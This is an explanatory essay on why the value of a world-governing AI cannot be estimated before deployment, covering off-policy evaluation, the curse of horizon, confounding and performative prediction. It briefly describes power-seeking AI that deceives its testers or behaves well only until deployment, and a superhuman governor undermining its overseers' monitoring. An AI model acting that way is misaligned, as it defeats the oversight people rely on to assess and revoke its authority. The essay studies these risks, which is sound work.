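# Why a World-Governing AI Policy Cannot Be Evaluated Before Deployment

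## What would evaluating a world-governing AI require?

A governing AI is an AI with open-ended authority to pursue long-range aims in the world without waiting for commands. It might set taxes, allocate water and energy, direct research and settle disputes between states, perhaps for decades. Evaluating it before deployment means estimating how well things would go if it had that authority. People have good methods for making such estimates about bridges, medicines and software, but most of those methods depend on conditions that a governing AI would not meet.

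No AI system governs the world today, so the question is hypothetical. *Cognitive Comparability and the Limits of Governance* (Rost, 2026) applies political theory to a milder arrangement, in which a superintelligent system (one more capable than any human institution) governs with limited authority, and treats even that as a possible future case. Much of what bears on the question comes from testing ordinary software and the AI agents now in use.

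### Oracles, genies and sovereigns

In his 2014 book *Superintelligence*, the philosopher Nick Bostrom sorted advanced AI systems into types he called castes. *Superintelligence 15*, a reading-group guide to the relevant chapter, gives short definitions. An oracle only answers questions. A genie carries out a high-level command and then waits for another. A sovereign acts autonomously in the world to pursue objectives that may be very long-range. Bostrom was interested in how people might keep control of each type, but the important difference for evaluation is how much each type leaves for a checker to inspect.

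Suppose a mathematician asks an oracle whether a conjecture is true, and the oracle returns a proof. The proof is a finished text. A checker can go through it line by line, or run it through a proof-checking program, before anyone relies on the theorem. (Not every answer is so convenient. Nobody can check a forecast of the wheat price in 2060 by reading it carefully.)

Suppose a city orders a genie to build a flood barrier across an estuary. When the work ends, inspectors can measure the barrier, close its gates and compare the result with the order. *Task AGI*, a page on the research site Alignment Forum, describes the genie as a "task-based AGI" (AGI stands for artificial general intelligence) and lists among its advantages that it can finish a task with limited effort and within a limited region of space and time. It can also ask its user questions before and during the work. Inspectors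 can still miss a harm that nobody thought to check for, such as the barrier ruining a fishery ten years later, but the task has a completion date and leaves a barrier they can examine.

An AI sovereign with a mandate to secure humanity's long-run flourishing never reaches a day when its full results are in. If it spends its first years raising energy taxes, closing several industries and moving the money into research, an inspector in year five might find that incomes have fallen. Either an excellent plan or a ruinous one could begin this way, and the same would be true if incomes had risen. The inspector can see only the first years of a plan whose worth depends on the rest.

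Bostrom acknowledges that the line between a genie and a sovereign is a fine one, and a genie told to "end poverty" would be about as hard to inspect as a sovereign. His category of sovereign also covers more than world-governing AIs. *Superintelligence 15* points out that it would include an AI with an office job and no plans to control the world. An employer could try out that AI for a month and dismiss it. The difficulty of evaluating a world-governing AI therefore comes from its scope and duration, not from autonomy alone.

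Bostrom considers having the AI, whether a genie or a sovereign, preview the outcome of its plan. The reading-group guide gives a reason to doubt that this would reveal flaws. The future is too large to describe fully in a conversation, so the AI would have to summarise, and its summary would expose a flaw only if the AI already suspected that people would object to it. An AI that was wrong about human values, and did not know in what way, would leave out the detail that mattered. The preview would also be a forecast by the system under test, so evaluators would have to check its accuracy too.

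### Policy, horizon and value

The problem is easier to state with three terms from decision theory and reinforcement learning, the branch of machine learning in which a system learns from rewards. A *situation* is the state of affairs in which a decision-maker has to act, such as a failed harvest, an expiring treaty or a new epidemic. An *action* is what the decision-maker does in response. A *policy*, written π, is a rule that assigns an action to every situation that could arise. A traffic light's policy might fit on a page, but a governing AI's policy includes what it would do in situations that nobody has yet imagined. The term is broader here than in politics, where a minister would call a carbon tax a policy. Here, a carbon tax is only an action that π might select.

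The *horizon* is the number of successive decisions, or the length of time, over which one judges the policy. An evening would be long enough to judge the traffic light, but judging a governing AI might take a century or more.

The *value* of the policy is then

V(π) = E[U(history of the world under π)].

The history is everything that happens from deployment to the horizon while π is in force. U assigns each complete history a number, with higher numbers for better histories, though people disagree about what U should be. E stands for expectation. Many histories could follow from the same policy because of chance events such as weather, accidents and discoveries, so V(π) is the average value of U across those histories, weighted by their probability.

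A made-up case shows why the average matters. Suppose π leads to a good history worth 100 with probability 0.9, and to a disaster worth −1,000 with probability 0.1. Then V(π) = 0.9 × 100 − 0.1 × 1,000 = −10. If carrying on without the AI is worth 0, deploying it is a mistake, even though nine runs in ten would look like a success.

U also applies to the history as a whole, so a governing AI, unlike most software that people test, cannot be evaluated by scoring each decision separately and adding up the scores. The value of a translation program is roughly the average quality of its translations, because one bad translation does not affect later ones. But a governing AI that banned a technology in its third year would change which situations it faced in its thirtieth.

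### What ordinary testing relies on

Engineers test a bridge design in an *environment separate from the world*, loading girders in a laboratory and putting a scale model in a wind tunnel, where no traffic depends on the result. They can run *repeated trials*, testing twenty girders instead of one to see how much the strength varies. They have a *known right answer*, because the design standard specifies what load the span must carry and how far it may bend, and they can measure both. Their *failures do little harm*, since only the girder is lost, and they often break one on purpose to find the breaking load.

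Testers of a translation program rely on the same conditions. They run it on archived sentences, so no user receives the output and an absurd translation only lowers a score. They can test thousands of sentences and repeat the test after each revision. The right answer is less definite than the engineers' gauge reading because one sentence has many good translations, but bilingual reviewers can supply reference translations and judge the doubtful cases.

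That softness has become a practical problem in testing AI agents, meaning AI systems that carry out multi-step tasks with software tools. Software engineers call whatever tells a tester that an output is correct a "test oracle" (unrelated to Bostrom's oracle). *Towards Risk-free AI Agent Deployment* (2026) describes why agents make this difficult. The same request may produce different, equally acceptable responses, and what is acceptable may depend on who is asking. *From Language Models to World-Acting Systems* (2026) finds that checks are firmest where results are structured, as in database fields, test results and transaction receipts. One such check generally cannot establish whether an agent has met a goal such as treating a person fairly. Even strict checks are limited. According to *Builder, Defender, Breaker* (2026), a proof checker or code analyser compares a product with a stated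 specification, but cannot settle whether the specification is what the world requires.

For a governing AI, each of these conditions holds for parts of the job and fails for the whole.

V(π) is about the actual world with π in force, and developers have no second copy of that world to test in. They could build separate environments, putting the AI in charge of a simulated economy or confronting it with the records of past crises. Carlsmith (2021), in *Is Power-Seeking AI an Existential Risk?*, observes that good behaviour is easier to ensure the more closely the conditions of use resemble those in which it has already been verified. For AI systems that understand their own strategic position, he thinks a near-identical match would be very difficult and perhaps impossible to achieve. The world changes, partly through the system's own actions. Moving from testing to real influence also changes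 the conditions, and a sophisticated system might recognise that change.

The developers also could not repeat a real deployment the way they could rerun a simulated drought ten thousand times. Deployment would yield one history, while V(π) is an average over many possible histories. In the hypothetical case above, that one history would probably look fine even though the policy was a bad bet. So even a completed deployment would leave V(π) uncertain, though it would reveal a great deal about how the world responds.

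A tester can check some of the AI's duties against a right answer, such as whether water reached a town. To evaluate the whole history, the tester would need U.

Evaluation by trial and error requires failures that people can recover from. Carlsmith notes that the damage from a fallen bridge or a crashed plane stays limited, while an engineered virus that escapes from a laboratory can become harder to contain as it spreads. He thinks AI systems that seek power against human wishes would be more like the virus, which leaves much less room for error. A governing AI would be granted power rather than take it, but the harm it caused could also be hard to reverse. Rost notes that legislatures can delegate authority to central banks and regulators because they can monitor them, assess their performance and take the authority back. A governing AI far more capable than its overseers threatens the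 monitoring on which assessment and revocation depend. If people did keep a dependable power to revoke its authority, they could recover from some failures, and this is the condition for evaluation that design could most improve.

### The exact claim

It would be easy to conclude too much from this. An AI that mismanages every simulated drought is a poor candidate for office, and developers who find that out before deployment have learned something worth knowing. Evidence is available. The claim is narrower:

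*Before deployment, nobody can have an estimate of V(π) with a known error, unless the estimate rests on assumptions about the world's response to π that only deployment could test.*

An estimate has a known error when the evaluator can justify its margin of error. The evaluator gives an estimate V̂ and a margin ε, and can show that |V̂ − V(π)| ≤ ε with a stated confidence, such as 95 percent. Pollsters do this when they report a result to within three points, and they can justify that margin as long as they know how they drew the sample.

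An evaluator of a governing AI could not do the same. Suppose two possible worlds, A and B, match in every observation anyone could make before deployment. In A, people and institutions adapt well to the AI's rule, and V(π) is 100. In B, they gradually lose skills and habits that everything else turns out to depend on, and V(π) is 0. Any evaluation method must rely on evidence available before deployment, which is the same in both worlds, so it gives the same estimate, V̂, in both. If V̂ is 50, it is wrong by 50 either way. Any other estimate is wrong by more than 50 in one of the worlds. In general, the larger of the two errors is at least half the difference between the values, |V_A − V_B|/2, and more evidence of the same kind does not reduce this bound. The evaluator can reduce it only by assuming that the actual world is not like B, and no observation made before deployment supports that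 assumption over its opposite.

Engineers can evaluate a bridge before it opens, even though one can invent such a pair of worlds for a bridge too, with steel that loses its strength on opening day in one of them. They have watched steel in many earlier bridges, so the assumption that it will behave the same way in the next one has already passed tests. The matching assumption for a governing AI, about how whole societies respond to its rule, has not been tested because no society has lived under that kind of rule.

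Given that reply, the claim is strongest for a policy that would transform the world, and weaker the more the world's response would resemble something people have already observed. A governing AI that changed almost nothing would be fairly easy to evaluate, but there would be little reason to want one. The main question is whether a feasible trial, or any other evidence people could gather, would tell worlds like A and B apart. The claim also allows that some untested assumptions will be credible enough to act on, though the margin of error will be only as reliable as those assumptions.

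### Early statements of the worry

Yampolskiy and Spellchecker (2016), in *Artificial Intelligence Safety and Cybersecurity*, asked how anyone would run standard tests on a superintelligent system, on what data, and how long they should expect to wait before seeing an effect. They rejected alpha and beta testing, in which a company releases almost-finished software to users who report its faults. They suggested that a person can play the part of the AI in tests of the safety mechanisms while AI stays at human level, but they saw no realistic way to run such adversarial tests beyond that level. They added that "only one test run would ever be possible," because a single failure might be unrecoverable, leaving no chance to learn from it.

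The remark relies on an analogy with computer security and on the view that safety at this level is all or nothing, both of which are disputable. The claim about V(π) doesn't depend on either, because a governing AI that was mediocre but far from catastrophic would be just as hard to score before deployment.

*Limits to Verification and Validation of Agentic Behavior* (2016) used the theory of computation to reach a related conclusion, that no general automated procedure can check an agent's possible actions against an explicit account of which actions are good. We therefore cannot be certain of a general AI's outcomes, though the paper allows that some confidence in one approach over another may be possible, within limits. The paper is about proof, whereas V(π) has to be measured, and a proof about the software would not show how the world would react to it.

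Carlsmith came closest to the present question by separating failures that occur before deployment from those that occur after it. He says a system has "bad inputs" if it would seek power in unintended ways under some circumstances. Developers would much prefer to encounter these inputs during training or testing, when they have more control and the system can do less harm. Some failures might go undetected then because the system deceives its testers. But Carlsmith also describes a case without deception, in which a system behaves well throughout testing and then goes wrong because deployment brings inputs, opportunities and capabilities that the tests were ill-suited to anticipate. He was writing about power-seeking rather than the quality of government, but the second case could arise with other faults too. He treats deployment as a single moment for simplicity, while noting that in practice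 it is sometimes gradual, with many separate decisions each giving a system somewhat more influence.

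## Can the historical record show how a new governing policy would do?

Governments have left long records of what they decided and what happened afterwards. A developer who cannot try out a governing AI could use these records to try to estimate how the world would have fared if the AI had made those decisions instead. Reinforcement learning researchers call this *off-policy evaluation*, which means estimating the value of one policy (the target policy) from data collected under another (the logging policy).

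*Doubly Robust Off-policy Value Evaluation for Reinforcement Learning* (Jiang and Li, 2015) notes that people need to estimate a new policy's performance from past data when running the policy would be expensive, risky, unethical or illegal. It names public policy as a field where controlled experiments are often hard to run. *Low Variance Off-policy Evaluation with State-based Importance Sampling* (Bossens and Thomas, 2022) cites successful uses of these methods in diabetes treatment and digital marketing. Those fields have records of many patients or customers, but an evaluation of a world-governing policy would have only one history of the world to draw on.

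### Weighting the past

Suppose an archive describes 100 droughts. Officials rationed water early in 20 of them and waited in the other 80. Suppose also, for now, that they chose as if at random, with a 20 percent chance of rationing early each time. The AI under evaluation would always ration early. Historians score each outcome from 0 to 100, and the droughts with early rationing average 60.

The evaluator weights each drought by the probability that the target policy would take the recorded action, divided by the probability that the logging policy would take it. A drought with early rationing gets a weight of 1/0.2 = 5, and one in which officials waited gets 0/0.8 = 0, because the AI would never have waited. The weighted average over the archive is (20 × 5 × 60)/100 = 60, the same as the simple average over the 20 droughts with early rationing. The weight of 5 corrects for these droughts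 being five times less common in the archive than they would be under the AI.

Governing takes a sequence of decisions, so the weights multiply. If officials faced two droughts in a row, only 4 percent of recorded pairs would match the AI's choices, and each matching pair would get a weight of 25. In general, for a recorded history i with H decisions,

wᵢ = [π_target(a₁|s₁) / π_logging(a₁|s₁)] × … × [π_target(a_H|s_H) / π_logging(a_H|s_H)],

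where π(a|s) is the probability that a policy takes action a in situation s. The estimate from n recorded histories, with outcomes U₁ to Uₙ, is

V̂ = (w₁U₁ + … + wₙUₙ)/n.

Statisticians call this importance sampling. *Off-policy Policy Evaluation For Sequential Decisions Under Unobserved Confounding* (Namkoong, Keramati and colleagues, 2020) sets out the standard result that the estimate is right on average if two conditions hold. The logging policy must have had some chance of taking every action the target policy would take, and no unrecorded factor can have influenced both the decisions and their results.

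An estimate that is right on average can still be far off in any one archive. Suppose a governing AI makes one decision a week, and past governments would have agreed with it 90 percent of the time, independently from week to week. That assumption is generous, since people hope the AI will govern better than past governments did. The chance that a recorded year matches all of the AI's choices is 0.9⁵², or about 1 in 240. Out of 240 recorded years, about one would match, and the evaluator would give the others a weight of zero and multiply the matching year's outcome by 240. Getting a hundred matching years would take about 24,000 recorded ones. The chance of matching for ten years is 0.9⁵²⁰, or about 1 in 6 × 10²³, so no archive could contain even one match.

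Researchers call this the curse of horizon. Liu, Bacon and Brunskill (2020), in *Understanding the Curse of Horizon in Off-Policy Evaluation via Conditional Importance Sampling*, proved a general version. Under mild conditions, and for long enough histories, the variance of the estimate from a single history (its spread over repeated samples) is at least

(V²/4) × e^(kH) − V²,

where V is the target policy's true value and k is a positive number that depends on how far apart the two policies are. Averaging over n histories divides the variance by n, which does little against a quantity that grows exponentially with H. Liu and colleagues also show what an evaluator would typically see. As histories lengthen, the weighted outcome of a recorded history almost always shrinks towards zero, and the average comes out right only because a very rare history carries an enormous weight. If the archive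 happens to lack that history, the estimate will be much too low.

In theory, enough data would eventually overcome this problem. But more data would not help with an action that nobody has ever taken, because the weight would then have a zero in the denominator. Worlds A and B in the earlier example differed only in how people responded to the AI's rule. If that response appears only after an action missing from the archive, the archive would look identical in both worlds, no matter how much more of the same data it held. The archive lacks *coverage*, which is how well the recorded data include the situations and actions that the target policy would bring about.

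### What the remedies assume

Researchers have spent two decades trying to control the product of weights. Their methods are useful, but each needs an assumption that plain importance sampling doesn't.

One of the oldest is to weight each reward only by the decisions that came before it. A decision in year nine cannot have affected the harvest in year two, so the weight for that harvest leaves out that decision's ratio. This *per-decision* weighting assumes that an evaluator can break the value of a history into dated rewards and add them up. That is awkward for a governing AI, since the worth of an early sacrifice may depend on what it leads to. Late rewards are also still weighted by almost the full product of ratios. Liu and colleagues show that the variance can still grow exponentially if later rewards matter nearly as much as earlier ones. They also show that it grows no faster than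 the square of the horizon if the discount factor (the fraction of its value a reward keeps for each step of delay) times the largest single-decision ratio does not exceed one. In the weekly example the largest ratio is 1/0.9, so the evaluator would have to discount the future by at least 10 percent a week. A benefit one year away would then count for at most about 1/240 of the same benefit today, which makes this discount a poor fit for judging an AI appointed for its long-range aims.

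Another approach avoids weights altogether. The evaluator fits a model of the world to the archive and calculates how the target policy would do in the model. Jiang and Li report that this works very well when the model can distinguish every situation exactly and the data contain each situation and action many times. In large problems many combinations never occur, so the model has to generalise from similar cases. If the true pattern lies outside the family of models under consideration, the estimate is biased, and the data generally cannot show by how much. Jiang and Li conclude that evaluators should be much warier of assumptions than people who are training a policy, because every assumption made in evaluation lowers the credibility of the result. (A simulation of society is a fitted model in this sense, and raises further questions of its own.)

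The *doubly robust* estimator combines the model with the weights. For a single decision it is

V̂ = model's prediction for the target policy + w × (actual outcome − model's prediction for the recorded action).

In the drought archive, suppose a model predicts an average score of 55 after early rationing, when the true average is 60. The estimate starts at 55 and adds the average correction over all 100 droughts. Each of the 20 droughts with early rationing contributes a correction of 5 × (60 − 55) = 25, and the other 80 contribute nothing, so the average correction is 5. The total is 60, even though the model was wrong. The estimate is right on average as long as the evaluator knows the logging probabilities. If those must be estimated too, at least one of the probabilities and the model must be correct, which is where the name comes from. A good model also reduces the variance, because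 the weights then multiply only small errors.

For long histories, the corrections still include a product of weights. Once every recorded history has departed from the AI's choices, all later weights are zero and nothing in the archive corrects the model. In the weekly example, that would happen within a few years even with thousands of records, and the rest of the estimate would come only from the model's forecast. Jiang and Li also show that even with a perfect model, the variance may stay large if the world is random enough. *Data-Efficient Off-Policy Policy Evaluation for Reinforcement Learning* (2016) extends the method with an estimator called MAGIC, which blends purely model-based estimates with weighted ones. A blend can make better use of a thin archive, but it still relies only on the model and the archive.

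*State-based* or marginal weights take a bolder step. The evaluator stops asking whether a whole sequence of decisions matches and asks how often each situation would arise under the target policy, compared with how often it arose under the logging policy. If severe droughts would be half as common under the AI, each recorded severe drought gets a weight of one half, whatever led up to it. No product remains. Liu and colleagues found that the variance then grows roughly with the square of the horizon, provided the ratios are bounded. (The improvement is not universal. They constructed a two-step problem in which plain weighting had a variance of 0.23, per-decision weighting 0.27 and state-based weighting 0.32, even though the evaluator knew the state ratios exactly.)

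The hard part is estimating how often a situation would arise under a policy that nobody has run, relative to how often it appears in the archive. An evaluator can build this estimate from single steps in the archive, working out where the AI's actions lead, then where its next actions lead from there. *Fitted Occupancy-Ratio Evaluation without Bellman Completeness* (van der Laan and Kallus, 2026) made this easier to justify. Earlier methods typically needed strong conditions on every intermediate step of the calculation, while this one needs the true ratio to lie within, or near, the family of functions that the evaluator fits. The archive must still cover the situations that the AI would reach. The description of a situation must also include everything that affects what happens next, so that two droughts with the same description are interchangeable. For one such method, Bossens and Thomas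 list further requirements, including a finite number of states and a stable long-run pattern in which the process keeps revisiting them. Unlike a reservoir, world history mostly does not follow such a pattern, because a world with nuclear weapons or antibiotics never returns to the situations that came before them.

Bossens and Thomas propose a remedy that suits government better. They leave out of the product any state in which the choice of action makes almost no difference, and most of a government's weekly decisions may be like that. If only 20 of the 520 decisions in a decade matter, and past governments would have agreed with the AI on 90 percent of those, then about 1 recorded decade in 8 matches, compared with 1 in 6 × 10²³ when all 520 count. But the evaluator has to know which decisions are negligible, and one version of the method identifies them using a model fitted to the archive.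 The AI is also likely to differ from past governments most where the stakes are highest. With 50 percent agreement on the 20 decisions, the figure is back to about 1 in a million.

### How much coverage is enough?

Much recent theory concerns how little coverage an evaluator needs. The simplest measure of coverage is the largest ratio, across all combinations of situation and action, of a combination's frequency under the target policy to its frequency in the data. If an emergency would be ten times as common under the AI as in the data, this ratio is at least ten. If the emergency would occur under the AI but is missing from the data, the ratio is infinite.

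An evaluator can relax this requirement by assuming more about the world. *A Unifying View of Coverage in Linear Off-Policy Evaluation* (Amortila, Krishnamurthy and colleagues, 2026) studies the case where the value of every situation and action is a weighted sum of known features. For a society, these might be income, life expectancy and the level of water in its reservoirs. The archive then doesn't have to contain every situation, as long as its features vary in the directions that matter for the target policy. For large samples, the paper's error bound is proportional to √(C/n), where C is a coverage number and n is the amount of data, so a policy with four times the C needs four times the data for the same accuracy. To use this result, an evaluator would need to know that a society's prospects under AI rule are a fixed weighted sum of indicators that historians have already recorded,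 and establishing that is close to answering the original question.

The horizon problem can remain even with assumptions about features. Che (2025), in *A Tutorial*, reviews a result on the related task of finding a good policy from fixed data. Even if the value of every policy is a weighted sum of d known features, and the data vary in all d directions, some problems require on the order of (d/2)^H samples, where H is the number of decisions. With 10 features and 10 decisions, that is nearly ten million. Errors in estimating the value of later steps feed into the estimates for earlier ones and can grow at each step back. Stronger coverage can reduce the requirement to a fixed power of H. In one favourable case that Che describes, with complete histories and coverage of every policy, the requirement grows with H⁷. For 520 decisions, H⁷ is about 10¹⁹, even before including the other factors,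 so a problem that theorists classify as tractable may still require far more data than any real archive contains.

All this assumes that the record shows the relevant state of the world. It rarely does, and historians often have to infer public trust or a government's true solvency from later events. Zhang and Jiang (2025), in *Statistical Tractability of Off-policy Evaluation of History-dependent Policies in POMDPs*, study problems with such hidden states (POMDP stands for partially observable Markov decision process). Earlier work had shown that suitable coverage makes evaluation feasible for target policies without memory, which respond only to what they currently observe. Zhang and Jiang proved that policies that respond to the whole past are much harder to evaluate if the evaluator does not model the environment. A simple model-based method avoids part of this difficulty. They left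 open a case that closely resembles government, in which the evaluator has models of the world but the *logging* policy has a memory.

### The two-lane construction

Jajoo (2026), in *Exponential Hardness of Off-Policy Evaluation under History-Dependent Logging*, answers that open case with a very small example. A traveller moves along a corridor with two lanes, 0 and 1, which look exactly alike. At each step, the traveller can continue in the same lane, take the upper gate, which leads to lane 0, or take the lower gate, which leads to lane 1. The only sign of the lane comes at the end of the corridor, where the traveller receives a reward of 1 with probability 1/4 in lane 0 and 3/4 in lane 1, and otherwise receives nothing.

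Two candidate worlds differ only in where "continue" leads if it is the traveller's first action. It leads to lane 0 in one world and lane 1 in the other. The target policy always continues, so its value is 1/4 in one world and 3/4 in the other. Evaluating the policy therefore requires finding out which world is real.

The logging policy chooses each action with probability 1/3 at the first step. Until it passes a gate, it continues with probability 2/3 at each later step. Once it has passed a gate, it repeats the last gate it used with probability 2/3. Any gate acts as a reset, because after the traveller passes one, the last gate used determines the lane in both worlds, regardless of where the first step led. The final reward then has the same probabilities in both worlds, so an episode with even one reset contains no information about the value of the target policy.

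Only episodes that continue to the end are informative. With H steps, they make up (1/3) × (2/3)^(H−2) of the data, which is about 1 in 7 at horizon 4 and 1 in 22,400 at horizon 24. Jajoo calculates that an evaluator needs 43 recorded episodes at horizon 4 and 143,982 at horizon 24 to estimate the value to within 1/8 with 90 percent probability. Each additional step multiplies the requirement by about 1.5. These figures apply to the best possible estimator, with complete descriptions of both worlds and unlimited computing power. In simulations with 512 datasets at each of six horizons, that estimator failed between 8.6 and 10.2 percent of the time, close to the predicted 10 percent. If the evaluator can instead collect episodes under the target policy, seven are enough at any horizon.

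The usual checks would not reveal the shortage of relevant data. The logging policy takes every action at least one time in six, and after the first step the traveller is in each lane at least a third of the time. These figures hold however long the corridor is. Counting the logging policy's memory as part of the state would make "lane 0, never reset" and "lane 0 after a reset" different states. Jajoo shows that this exposes the shortage but does not fix it, because the "never reset" state becomes exponentially rare as the corridor gets longer.

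A political version might involve the danger in world B, a gradual loss of skills. Suppose past societies often handed important functions to outside experts or automatic systems but always took them back after some years, and people then relearned what they had forgotten. Historians could have records of thousands of these episodes, with every kind of handover and every level of skill well represented, but none would show what happens when nobody takes the function back.

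The result rests on a worst-case construction, and Jajoo does not claim that typical problems behave this way. It appears in a single-author preprint, and Jajoo acknowledges using ChatGPT to develop the arguments and draft the text. But the proofs of the main theorem and the sample-size results have passed a mechanical check in Lean 4, a proof-checking program, so an error in them is unlikely. The check does not show how often real records resemble the corridor.

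One of the control experiments also gives a more hopeful result. If the record shows the lane at the second step, the evaluator needs only four episodes from the same logging policy. In the political version, regular tests of people's skills might reveal the decline long before its consequences arrived. Better records can therefore replace a great many longer ones, but someone has to know in advance to measure skills.

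### Past governments as the logging policy

Historical data on government are much worse than the data these theorems assume. The first problem is that there are too few records. If 200 states had each left a perfect weekly record for a century, we would have 20,000 years of government. If each weekly decision had a 90 percent chance of agreeing with the AI's, about 83 of those years would match the AI's decisions in every week. The chance that even one of the 2,000 decades would match in every week is about 3 in 10²¹.

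Those 200 records also depend on one another, because states trade, fight and copy each other's laws, and a slump or an epidemic reaches most of them at once. For an AI that governs the world, the proper unit of observation is a world history, and there is only one. Jiang and Li give a standard formula for a guaranteed margin of error from n independent histories. At 95 percent confidence it is b × √(ln 40 / 2n), where b is the range of possible weighted outcomes. With n = 1 the margin is 1.36b, which is wider than the whole range. Reducing it to a tenth of the range would take 185 independent histories. Jiang and Li say that practitioners usually find the formula too strict and use a looser approximation, but that also requires many independent histories.

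The record also omits some of the reasons for past decisions. The drought example assumed that officials rationed water as if at random. Suppose instead that they rationed early when engineers warned them privately that a reservoir was failing. The archive would show early rationing followed by severe shortages, and the evaluator would blame the rationing. Statisticians call the engineers' warning an unobserved confounder, an unrecorded factor that affects both the decision and the outcome. *Uncertainty Quantification and Causal Considerations for Off-Policy Decision Making* (2025) explains that ruling this out requires a decision-maker who acted only on information in the dataset, plus perhaps some unrelated randomness such as a coin toss. Cabinets also act on information that never enters the archive. Past governments also left no record of how likely they were to make each decision, so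 the evaluator has to estimate that probability, which is the denominator of every weight.

Namkoong and colleagues state that off-policy evaluation is generally impossible if hidden factors can influence decisions without limit, and that even a little influence on every decision can make the bias grow exponentially with the number of decisions. As a rough illustration, if hidden reasons distort each weekly weight by 1 percent, always in the same direction, the weight for a ten-year history is wrong by a factor of 1.01⁵²⁰, or about 177. This problem arises where people most want to use old records. *Confounding-Robust Policy Evaluation in Infinite-Horizon Reinforcement Learning* (2020) observes that hidden confounders are generally present in the same fields where cost or ethics rules out experiments.

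Evaluators can assume a limit on how strongly hidden factors influenced each decision and calculate every policy value consistent with that limit. *A Survey of Reinforcement Learning For Economics* (2026) describes the result as a set rather than a number. *PAC Guarantees for Reinforcement Learning* (2026) treats the estimate as trustworthy despite the confounding if the range is narrow, and calls for other data if it is wide. However, the archive cannot confirm the assumed limit.

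Narrow ranges are possible when hidden reasons affected only one decision. Namkoong and colleagues think this is realistic in a number of settings, including policy-making. In their main example, doctors decide whether to give antibiotics to a patient who has just arrived with sepsis, partly for reasons that never enter the record, and then follow a standard protocol. Some government decisions are similar. Ministers might negotiate a currency union in private and then follow published rules for years. But over a century of wars, budgets and appointments, hidden reasons affect more than one decision.

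The last gap in the historical record is that it contains no period of rule by a superhuman actor. An AI might draft and negotiate a thousand treaties at once, which no government has been able to do, so the record has no coverage of that action. Even a familiar action may not be the same action when an AI takes it. When a central bank raises interest rates, people expect it to make mistakes, face criticism and perhaps reverse course, and they may respond to who is deciding as well as to the decision. An evaluator can treat a rate increase by an AI as the same action only by assuming that this difference does not matter.

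### Staying close to familiar policies

A defender of the historical method could reply that the AI need not be so unfamiliar. Its designers could require it to govern much as competent governments already have, and depart from precedent only occasionally. Liu and colleagues tie the growth of the variance to the distance between the two policies, so a smaller distance should make the archive more useful. It does, by a great deal. These are the chances that a recorded history matches the AI's weekly decisions throughout:

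| Agreement with past governments | One year | Ten years | A hundred years |
|---|---|---|---|
| 90% | 1 in 240 | 1 in 6 × 10²³ | 1 in 9 × 10²³⁷ |
| 99% | 1 in 1.7 | 1 in 186 | 1 in 5 × 10²² |
| 99.9% | 1 in 1.05 | 1 in 1.7 | 1 in 182 |

At 99 percent agreement, the imaginary archive of 2,000 decades would contain about 11 matches, a small but real sample. At 99.9 percent, an evaluator could learn something about a century, given records of enough centuries. So the reply's arithmetic is right, and the reply identifies the kind of governing AI for which history would be most informative.

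Agreement of 99 percent still leaves about five departures from precedent in a decade. These could determine most of the AI's value if they concern whether to go to war, but they hardly matter if they concern the dates of public holidays. The table also assumes that past governments sometimes did what the AI would do. If even one of the five departures is an action no government has ever taken, the chance of a match is zero rather than 1 in 186.

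Designers can build in this kind of caution. Che describes a technique called pessimism, which lowers an action's estimated value according to how rarely it appears in the data, so that a policy trained on those estimates keeps to actions that are well represented there. But designers who use it have to give up on finding the best policy. In general, Che says, the most they can promise is a policy comparable to the behaviour in the dataset. They cannot tell how one policy would perform just from knowing how another did, so they cannot use the data to guarantee an improvement on the behaviour recorded in them. A governing AI with that guarantee would be about as good as past governments. People might still want one because it was faster or harder to bribe, but the case for giving an AI open-ended authority usually rests on its doing much better.

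van der Laan and Kallus offer a compromise for a policy that sometimes leaves familiar ground. Their "coverage-stopped" estimate counts the value that a policy accumulates up to the first combination of situation and action that the data do not cover, and ignores everything afterwards. It also indicates how much of the policy's time falls within the covered part. If no reward is ever negative, the result is a safe lower bound: the policy is worth at least this much.

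But rewards can be negative, and a disaster worth −1,000 after the cut-off would make the bound false. An evaluator could set zero at the worst possible outcome, so that no reward is negative. The bound then holds, but it treats everything after the AI's first unprecedented act as if the worst had happened. An AI that did something new in its first week would score close to the minimum, however good or bad the new act was.

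## What happens to a test result when the policy changes the world?

A test measures how well a policy performs in the world that supplied the test data. If the policy would change that world, the result can mislead even when the data are plentiful and accurate. Economists argued about this problem long before anyone tested an AI, because publishing a forecast can change how people behave.

### Forecasts that alter their own outcome

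Perdomo (2025), in *Revisiting the Predictability of Performative, Social Events*, traces the debate to the economist Oskar Morgenstern, who argued in his 1928 thesis that accurate economic forecasts are generally impossible because a public forecast can defeat itself. If a ministry announces a wheat shortage, farmers may plant more wheat and prevent it. The ministry could allow for that and announce a smaller shortage, but farmers would then react to the smaller figure, and it isn't obvious that the corrections would ever settle on an accurate forecast.

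In 1954 Herbert Simon and, separately, Emile Grunberg and Franco Modigliani proved that a published forecast can be correct even when it changes the outcome. Suppose a candidate would win 60 percent of the vote if nobody published a forecast, and each point above 50 in a published forecast lowers her vote by half a point because some supporters stay at home. A forecast of 60 produces a vote of 55, and a forecast of 55 produces 57.5, but a forecast of about 56.7 produces a vote of about 56.7. The proofs used fixed-point theorems from topology. In this simple case, if the vote changes continuously with the forecast, a graph of vote against forecast must somewhere cross the line on which the two are equal.

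That proves an accurate forecast exists, but to find it, the forecaster has to know how strongly voters react. Perdomo notes that the 1954 papers did not address how to find such forecasts efficiently.

Robert Lucas made a related argument in 1976, now known as the Lucas critique. Economists would estimate how the economy behaved under existing policy, then use the estimates to predict the effects of a new one. Lucas argued that such estimates partly reflect what people expect the government to do, so they can change when the policy does. Suppose unemployment has been lower in years of higher inflation. If a government raises inflation on purpose to create jobs, workers and firms may build the higher inflation into wages and prices, and the extra jobs may disappear. The old data, though accurate, came from people who did not expect the new policy.

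One response is to model the preferences and constraints behind people's behaviour, hoping that these stay the same when policy changes. There is less reason to expect this of a policy that would also change what people want.

### A loan book that reacts to its forecasts

*Performative Prediction* (Perdomo, Zrnic and colleagues, 2021) gave the problem a general mathematical form. The paper calls a prediction *performative* if it influences the outcome it is meant to predict. Its main device is the *distribution map*, D(θ), which is the distribution of data that the world would produce if people deployed the model defined by the numbers θ. Ordinary machine learning assumes that D(θ) is the same for every θ.

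The *performative risk* of a model is its average loss on the data that it brings about:

PR(θ) = E[ℓ(Z; θ)], with Z from D(θ).

Z is a data point, and the loss ℓ measures how badly the model did on it. θ appears twice in the formula because it sets the predictions and also shapes the data. A test before deployment can cover only the effect on predictions, because it scores the new model θ on data that the world produced under the old model θ₀. It measures E[ℓ(Z; θ)] with Z drawn from D(θ₀).

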